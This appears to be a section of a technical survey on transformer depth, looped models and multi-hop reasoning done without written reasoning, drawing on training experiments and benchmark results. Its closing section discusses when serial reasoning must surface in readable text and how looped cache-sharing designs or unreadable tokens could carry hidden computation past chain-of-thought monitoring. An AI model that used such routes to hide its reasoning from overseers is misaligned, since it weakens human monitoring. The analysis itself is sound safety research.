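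## Training experiments on depth and iteration

Every construction so far uses hand-chosen weights. Researchers test whether gradient descent reaches similar weights by training small models on artificial tasks and measuring how many layers a model needs to succeed.

If a model learns the task, its depth is enough for the lengths and accuracy tested. Failure can come from the data or the optimiser as well as from insufficient depth, so the most informative experiments keep the depth constant and change something else.

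### Depth and width on shuffled objects

Merrill and Sabharwal tested their theory on running products in A5. The model reads a list of permutations of five objects and must give, at every position, the combined effect of all the permutations so far. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this at every length. They trained ordinary transformers, without loops, on 100 million lists of various lengths up to 1,024.

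One series of models had a width of 512 and 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21 or 24 layers. The other had six layers and a width of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024. For each model, Merrill and Sabharwal recorded n, the last position at which accuracy on new lists was at least 95%. They trained models of the same size from several random starting points, or seeds, and kept only the best result. Straight lines fit both series closely:

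d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 (r² = 0.93)

n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 (r² = 0.98)

Here d is the number of layers, w is the width, and r² is the share of the variation each line accounts for. Doubling the length of the list takes 4.8 more layers, while doubling the width adds only about seven permutations to the list. For a list of 64, the first line gives 4.8 × 6 − 15.8 = 13 layers. With only six layers, the second line gives log₂ w = (64 + 41.7) / 7.2 ≈ 14.7 for the same list, or a width of about 26,000.

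| List length | Layers at width 512 (first line) | Width at six layers (second line) | Layers in the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.2 | about 1,200 | 25 |
| 64 | 13.0 | about 26,000 | 29 |
| 128 | 17.8 | about 12 million | 33 |
| 256 | 22.6 | about 3 trillion | 37 |

All the widths in the table are extrapolations, since the widest trained model was 1,024 wide. The two lines agree at the only size included in both series, six layers and a width of 512, where the first gives a length of 23.3 and the second gives 23.1.

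The learned slope of 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the construction's 4 with separate weights in each layer, and below its 8 with a repeated block. In total, the trained models need far fewer layers than the construction. They can use fewer because the construction gives a sufficient depth, not necessarily the minimum, and because it is correct on every list, while the trained models only have to reach 95% accuracy.

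The fits are weaker evidence for the exact laws than their r² values suggest, because they cover a narrow range. On the fitted lines, the depth series runs from a length of about 23 to about 313, and the width series from about 9 to 30. If the four width results lay exactly on their line, a power law with n proportional to w^0.6 would still fit them with an r² of 0.97 on logarithmic scales. Under that law, the required width would grow only like n^1.7, whereas the theory predicts growth faster than any power of n if TC0 ≠ NC1. Four widths can't distinguish these two kinds of growth. Similarly, a length proportional to d^1.9 would fit points on the depth line with an r² of 0.96. The experiment does show that, at these sizes, extra layers extend the length far more than extra width does.

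Keeping the best seed is appropriate for testing what gradient descent can find, but it doesn't measure how often gradient descent finds it. A single training run could end up well below either line.

### Each extra layer doubles the number of hops

Sanford and colleagues found a closer match between training and theory on k-hop induction heads, a task in which the model jumps k times to the token after the last earlier copy of the current one. They trained masked transformers with 2 to 6 layers and between 500,000 and 5 million parameters. Each input was a string of 100 tokens from an alphabet of four symbols, with a random k from 0 to 16, and the model had to give the k-hop answer at every position.

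Four layers were enough when the number of hops, k, was at most 4, five were enough for k up to 8, and six for k up to 16. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could learn. More detailed measurements put the threshold at ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, exactly the number in the theorem. Wider models also needed a depth that grew with log k. Since 16 was the largest k tested, the experiment does not show where six layers start to fail.

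The attention patterns are evidence that the models also learned the method in the proof. Many heads attended from a position to the one reached after some number of hops, and these are the intermediate results that doubling combines. The A5 fits provide no such evidence, because different algorithms can need a similar number of layers.

### Parity and the need for hints

Two layers are enough to compute parity in theory, but London and Kanade could not train a two-layer transformer to do it using only the correct final answers. Their models had four attention heads, and the input strings ranged from 20 to 300 bits. Some models had a causal mask, some had no mask, and some had a causal mask and n filler tokens after the n input bits. None of them did better than guessing at any length.

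London and Kanade then added hints, which are labels for intermediate results. For the masked model without filler tokens, they labeled each bit with the parity of the string up to that point. For the other two models, they provided n labels, the j-th of which was 1 if the whole string contained at least j ones. The first layer of a simple majority-gate circuit for parity computes these same values.

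| Model, trained with hints | Accuracy, averaged over three seeds |
|---|---|
| masked, no filler tokens | falls to guessing by 100 bits |
| no mask, no filler tokens | nearly perfect up to about 200 bits |
| masked, n filler tokens | higher still on long strings |

With a mask, only the last token can attend to the whole string, so the model has to do the counting there. Removing the mask or adding filler tokens solves this problem. Filler tokens helped more, perhaps because they give the model separate places for partial results.

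But the masked model without filler tokens also received different hints, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filler tokens. The threshold hints specify a parallel method, which the model only has to copy. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to use filler tokens when the training labels specify what to compute at those tokens. It doesn't show that gradient descent would find this use without such labels, and it doesn't concern iteration, since majority gates compute parity at constant depth.

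The A5 and k-hop models were also trained with a label at every position. In the A5 task, the label at position 3 requires only two multiplications, so each long list also contains a series of easier problems. This may be one reason those models' results came so close to the theory.

### Trained loops often work one step at a time

In theory, a looped transformer can compute the running products of n permutations in about log n loops by combining them in pairs. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained looped models on this task and checked after every loop which positions already had their final answer. The models that learned the task instead worked from left to right, solving a roughly constant number of additional positions in each loop.

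That number depended on how many loops the models had during training. For products in A5, the table compares the speed training required (the list length divided by the number of loops) with the speed the models learned.

| Positions per loop required | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions per loop learned | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 | about 2.5 |

A model with as many loops as list items learned to solve one item per loop, although the same architecture could in principle solve many more per loop. Even models trained with only about log₂ n + 3 loops did not learn to combine items in pairs. On lists of 32 permutations of four objects, such a model got 69% of the positions right with 8 loops. Running it for 16 loops raised this to 97%, because the later positions only needed more loops. After 48 loops, accuracy had fallen to 78% because the model kept changing correct answers.

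Weight sharing seems to determine which method the model learns. According to the same paper, ordinary transformers with separate weights in each layer do learn the pairwise method on these tasks, which agrees with the logarithmic fit of Merrill and Sabharwal.

Complexity theory also failed to predict which products are hard to learn. The 60 permutations in A5 and the full set of 120 permutations of five objects give equally hard problems, both complete for NC1. The looped models learned A5 but failed on the full set when they had to learn the multiplication table and the left-to-right method together. The table has 14,400 entries for the full set and 3,600 for A5. When the models were trained on the table first, they also learned the full set, reaching 99% accuracy on lists of 32 permutations after 32 loops.

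The learned speed also depended heavily on the random seed. In one group of 16 looped models that differed only in their seeds, speed on A5 ranged from 0.08 to 1.03 positions per loop.

*Inside the Loop* (2026) gives the clearest example of a model failing to learn a task that it could express. The task is to follow a permutation for a given number of hops from a starting point. A block of four layers, repeated eight times with the same weights, solved it with every random seed. An ordinary model with 32 separate layers never did under the same training, although it could have expressed the solution because its layers could contain eight copies of the block. It succeeded with a lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, or when its intermediate layers received their own training signal. Models below a certain minimum depth, however, failed regardless of how much weight sharing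 they used.

### Where a model stores its facts

In the tasks so far, the prompt contains everything needed for the answer, apart from fixed rules such as a multiplication table. Language models also have to combine facts they learned in training. To complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a model must first retrieve John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 40,000 invented facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities, drawn from 200 relations.

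The training data included every fact on its own and 273,600 two-hop questions, but these questions used only 95% of the facts. Each test question combined two facts from the other 5%, which had not appeared in any combination during training.

A block of four layers failed completely to combine the new facts when it was used once. When it was used twice, it learned to combine them after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and when it was used four times, it needed about 2,000. An ordinary model with eight separate layers, which does as much computation as the block used twice, never got any new combination right. It often found the intermediate entity but failed at the second step.

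In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of data to find out why. They tested the two positions in the chain separately, first with an ordinary eight-layer model and then with one whose upper four layers used the same weights as the lower four.

| First fact | Second fact | Separate weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| seen in combinations | seen in combinations | perfect | 1.00 |
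| seen only alone | seen in combinations | succeeds, but late in training | 0.97 |
| seen in combinations | seen only alone | near chance | 0.97 |
| seen only alone | seen only alone | near chance | 0.84 |

The ordinary model fails only when it has never had to combine the second fact with another. It has identified the intermediate entity by layer 5, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. But when a fact appears only on its own in training, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers learn only to turn it into an output token, so the upper layers don't store the fact.

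Two results support this explanation. For facts that appear alone, a simple linear map predicts the final vector almost perfectly from the vector at layer 5, so the upper layers do little more than re-encode it. When the researchers trained only the upper layers further, giving them the single facts as internal vectors, accuracy rose substantially on the combinations that had failed. Sharing weights works for a similar reason, because the upper layers then also store whatever the lower layers do.

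The gain from sharing was smaller outside the artificial language. On ordinary English questions built from Wikidata, the same design reached 0.79 when only the second fact had not appeared in a combination before, and 0.66 when neither fact had. The versions with and without sharing both have eight layers, so depth does not explain the difference in their results.

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, found a related difference between looped and ordinary models. They trained models on the biographies of up to 100,000 invented people and measured how much information about a stored fact they could read from the vectors at each depth. Looped models reached half of the final amount after 23% to 65% of their total depth. Ordinary models of the same width and total depth reached it only after 81% to 88%, which leaves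 few layers for a second step that uses the fact. When looped models were trained with a separate signal for each loop, almost all of the information was readable after the first loop.

### Longer chains, a few hops per loop

The same November 2026 study measured how far looped models can follow a chain of stored facts. The models, some of which Kohli and colleagues had released, repeat a block of four layers. They first learned 2,000 facts about 200 entities and 10 relations, and then learned to answer multi-hop questions, with more hops added whenever accuracy at the current length exceeded 95%. Each prompt contained a starting entity and a list of relations, and the models were trained only on the final answer.

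Massoli and colleagues trained some models with six loops and others with a number that varied at random between two and eight. They then tested every model with one to ten loops on chains of 2 to 25 hops, using 750 chains of each length. They counted a length as solved if accuracy, averaged over four models of the same kind, was at least 80%.

| | Six loops in training | Two to eight loops in training |
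|---|---|---|
| Longest chain in training | 13 hops | 19 or 22 hops |
| Longest chain solved | 15 hops, at loop 7 | 25 hops, at loop 10 |
| Effect of further loops | none at loop 8, then a fall to 14 hops | longer chains with every loop |

With a varying number of loops, the longest solved chain grew with each additional loop. At ten loops it reached 25 hops, the longest chain in the test, so the true limit may be higher. But the models had trained on chains of up to 19 or 22 hops, so they went only a few hops beyond their training.

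Most of the difference between the fixed-loop and varying-loop models comes from training on longer chains. When Massoli and colleagues stopped training both after the 13-hop stage, the longest chain solved within ten loops was 14 to 17 hops for the fixed-loop models and 16 or 17 for the varying-loop models. Continuing training to 19 hops raised the varying-loop result to 24 or 25.

Each loop typically added two or three hops. The k-hop models of Sanford and colleagues handled many more hops per layer, because each position in their strings could find its own next hop at the start. In this task, the position of the fifth relation has no entity to start from until the first four hops are complete. To use doubling, the model would have to combine whole relations in advance, each a table with an entry for each of the 200 entities.

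Massoli and colleagues also checked that the model moves along the chain. In ten-hop questions, they found the latest entity the model had worked out and replaced the part of the vector that identifies it with the same part from another question. When they did this at loops 2 to 5, the final answer changed to the one that follows from the new entity in 79% to 97% of cases. One loop after a replacement at loops 2 to 4, the next two entities in the chain had changed in 81% to 98% of cases and the third in 31% to 71%, while the fourth was almost unaffected. This fits the model moving two or three hops per loop.

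### Two hops after a trillion tokens of ordinary text

Models trained on general text can fail at far shorter chains. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens of web text. Some were transformers, and others replaced attention with a memory of fixed size. One test stated the birth years of three people and then introduced three more, giving each one's birth year only as the same as that of someone in the first group. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group without writing any reasoning. Guessing among the three years would be correct 33.3% of the time.

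The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, as a model would if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. Every other model scored within five points of guessing. When Allen-Zhu put 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements, the transformers lost most of this advantage. Without the unrelated text, all the models scored at least 99.1% on a one-hop version, which asked for a year that the text stated directly.

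All the facts are in the prompt, so the failure cannot be due to where they are stored in the weights. Insufficient depth is also an unlikely cause. The largest models have 32 layers, and two hops require only three under the k-hop theorem, although names of several tokens may require a few more. Allen-Zhu reports that transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters learn multi-hop retrieval when the training data contain many examples of it. Those transformers had extra connections between neighbouring tokens, but the same connections did not solve the problem in the large models.

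The likely cause is therefore that ordinary web text provides too little training signal for the skill. Allen-Zhu recommends adding retrieval and multi-hop examples to the training data from an early stage. The large runs did not test this remedy, and larger models with more training data may learn the skill without it. Each of the largest runs costs about $100,000, so few researchers can afford to test these possibilities by varying one factor at a time.

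In the A5 and k-hop experiments, where the training data contained only the task and every position had a label, depth limited the trained models roughly as the theory predicts. In several other experiments, a model failed at first but succeeded at the same depth after the researchers changed the learning rate, the labels or the weight sharing. A failure in training is therefore weak evidence that a model has too few layers, unless the researchers have also tried such changes.

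## Tests of released language models that answer without written reasoning

Outside researchers can choose a released model's prompt but not its depth, weights or training data. To measure what the model can compute in one pass, they make it begin its answer with the first token it writes. The model can then process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, but it can compute sequentially only from one layer to the next.

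Some testers begin the model's reply with "Answer:" so that no reasoning can come first. Others tell the model not to reason and check that the company's interface reports zero reasoning tokens. Limiting the reply's length is less strict. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) limits replies to 32 tokens on some benchmarks, and acknowledges that each of those tokens takes another pass through the model.

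### Filler tokens and repeated problems

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt tested models on 907 mostly easy competition problems and on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. He added the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler tokens after each competition problem, and the numbers from 1 to 100 after each arithmetic problem.

| Model | Competition problems: no filler → filler | Arithmetic: no filler → filler |
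|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% → 51.0% | 46.8% → 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% → 44.0% | 44.0% → 52.2% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 12.1% → 12.9% | 8.0% → 9.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% → 20.8% | 15.8% → 14.3% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no gain on arithmetic, which agrees with earlier studies of models released before 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the oldest model with a measurable gain.

The content of the filler hardly matters. Dots raised Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems to 50%, and Latin dummy text raised it to 51%. Five copies of the problem also gave 51%, and two copies gave 49%. Copies may help because the causal mask prevents the opening words of a problem from attending to its end, but lets the same words in a second copy attend to the whole first copy. On arithmetic, however, ten copies raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53% to 68%, while filler lowered it to 32%.

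Greenblatt avoided older problem sets such as AIME, an American mathematics contest. Opus 4.5 answered 80% to 90% of those problems correctly without written reasoning and did no worse on the hard ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

The gains fit the theory that filler tokens add width but not iteration. Under that theory, the gains should be limited and level off as more fillers are added. Opus 4.5 solved between 50% and 52% of the problems with 100 to 3,000 fillers, but 90.6% when it could write up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

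No score on these competition problems could have contradicted the theory, because the theorems concern inputs of unbounded length and the problems are short. Nobody knows how many dependent steps the problems need, so all of them might fit into one pass of a model with better weights. If filler had raised Opus 4.5's score to 90%, that would have shown only that the problems needed more parallel work, not more steps. The gap between filler and written reasoning may also come from training, since developers train models to write out their reasoning but not to use filler. Greenblatt adds that filler may help only with arithmetic, which many of the problems involve.

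### Chains of facts

Questions that combine several facts have a clearer serial structure. To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", a model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt built such questions from largely unrelated facts with many possible answers, so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

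Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions with filler, and 46% and 18% without it. GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%, and no model did clearly better than guessing on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off reasoning, so Greenblatt counted every reply with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that hidden reasoning still inflated its scores.

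The number of layers is probably not what stops these models after three hops. When Greenblatt put a table of the possible answers for each hop into the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 solved every three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. From memory, it did worse than Opus 4, which got only 7% of the three-hop questions right. As in the controlled training experiments, retrieving the later facts from the weights seems harder than chaining the steps. How a model learned a fact also matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models could not combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could combine one with a natural fact.

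A correct answer doesn't prove that the model followed the chain. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied two small open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, on two- to four-hop questions from the MQuAKE benchmark. They copied the vector from one position and layer into a separate prompt and recorded which entity the model then named. If the model takes one hop after another, the intermediate entities should appear in earlier layers than the answer.

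On two-hop questions, the intermediate entity appeared in earlier layers than the final answer. On four-hop questions, the order reversed. Llama 3's final answer appeared at the last position at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate entity appeared at the subject of the question at layer 5.6. Decoding from such early layers is noisy, but the reversal remained after Liu and colleagues filtered out doubtful matches. They conclude that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention layers select among them.

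Their counts of correct answers also suggest that the model used shortcuts. When Llama 3 knew every individual fact a question required, it correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions, 41% of three-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model, was near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions, so many MQuAKE answers are probably easy to guess from the people and places in the question.

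### What models compute at the filler tokens

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) examined the internals of two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while the models answered without written reasoning.

| Example question | DeepSeek V3: no filler → filler | Kimi K2: no filler → filler |
|---|---|---|
| The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
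| The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The equations gained the most even though they form a chain of four steps (102, 81, 243, 164), which seems to conflict with the view that filler adds only width. To see how DeepSeek V3 solved them, the researchers applied its final output step to vectors from earlier layers, which shows the token each vector is closest to producing. Without filler, the values appeared at the answer position in successive layers, in the order of the chain. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but spread across the filler positions. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. So the model already had enough layers for the four steps, and filler gave it more positions in which to carry them out. The researchers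 compared these patterns visually, on a single task.

The answers depend on what the filler positions hold. On a simpler task, adding a number to one recalled fact, the researchers replaced the stored results at 100 dots with those from another question. The other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases from the vectors at the filler positions alone, using a second language model to interpret the decoded tokens.

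### GPT-6 Astra

Scores rose sharply in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.5 on 37 benchmarks, including these.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chained lookups, up to 10 hops | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
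| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Adding 500 filler tokens raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by another 12 points, but adding ten lowered its score on a numerical strategy test by 14 points.

The same analysis estimates a time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra solves almost everything in ten of the benchmarks. A fit to the short-answer benchmarks alone gives 2.5 hours, but adding ten hypothetical benchmarks of longer tasks, on which Astra is assumed to score zero, lowers this to 19 minutes.

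Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026) uses 24 newly written questions, so memorised answers are a less likely explanation for its results. Several of the questions start from a city whose airport is named after a person. The model has to count the letters in that person's surname and name the element with that atomic number. These questions differ in how they identify the city.

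| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The last capital down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts, so the drop from 70% to 62% could be due to chance. Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five hops when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two or three.

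The reason for the jump is unclear. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), the technology publication The Information reported that Astra is a looped transformer, and OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the use of loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and guesses that the model uses three or four loops. A model with a fixed number of loops has fixed depth, so the theorems still apply to it.

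Subramani suspects that loops help because the model gets several chances to retrieve facts from the same weights. That would agree with the training experiments on shared layers, but OpenAI attributes the gain to a generally more capable model. Deciding between these explanations would require training the same model with and without loops.

### Unknown depth, unknown steps and averages

Testing the depth limits requires a model of known depth and a task with a known minimum number of dependent steps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the layer counts of their leading models. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure that companies could disclose.

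It builds on a definition from *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), which counts the longest chain of simple operations, such as adding two numbers, that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. A sum of n numbers counts as log₂ n operations. Of the four open Gemma 3 models from Google that the paper analyses, the smallest has a count of at most 4,490 and the largest at most 11,662.

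The number of steps a task needs is usually unknown too. Human working time is a poor substitute, since people also spend time on work that a transformer can do in parallel. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* reports that, among open models, having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with twice the time horizon, but adds that other differences between the models could explain this.

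Benchmarks also report averages, while most of the theorems concern the worst case. A model could fail on some inputs of every length and still score 99%. Products of permutations from A5 largely avoid this problem, because any list can be disguised as a random one. To do this, one inserts a random permutation and its inverse between every two neighbours and merges each with the item next to it. One also multiplies the last item by another random permutation and undoes its effect at the end. A model that gave the right product for well over half of all random lists could therefore solve every list by a majority vote over many disguised versions of it. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no fixed-depth model can do this at every length.

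*Ceiling of a Task* includes a test of this kind on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described the permutations as rotations of an object and listed the effect of each one, and the model had to name the final orientation. With no written reasoning, or with filler in its place, no model got more than 3% right. Guessing among the 60 orientations would get 1.7% right.

The paper treats this as agreement with the theory, but the result is weak evidence about depth. The models failed even on lists of four rotations, while four-layer transformers that the same researchers trained on the task could track about 30 rotations. They did just as badly on two other groups whose products TC0 circuits can compute. The models more likely failed because they had too little training on the task than because they had too few layers. Even with full written reasoning, the largest model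 got only 62% of the four-rotation lists right.

### From depth limits to written reasoning

Safety researchers often infer from the depth limits that long serial reasoning must appear in the text a model writes, because in an ordinary transformer only a written token can carry results from the last layers back to the first. The inference holds only if the task has more dependent steps than one pass can carry out and the model has no other route back to its early layers. Natural examples of such tasks are known only under conjectures such as TC0 ≠ NC1, and only for inputs beyond some unknown length. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a looped design with another route back. The early loops at one token can use results from the late loops at previous tokens, so hidden depth grows with the length of the text, even if the text is filler. The theorems also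 don't require the tokens that carry information to be understandable to a person. Existing depth already allows fairly long computations, since Astra follows ten lookups without error, and in theory 80 layers are enough to run any finite automaton on an input of 262,144 symbols. The inference is therefore reasonable for computations with many thousands of steps and no known parallel shortcut, but weak for a chain of ten or twenty steps, which may fit into a single pass.
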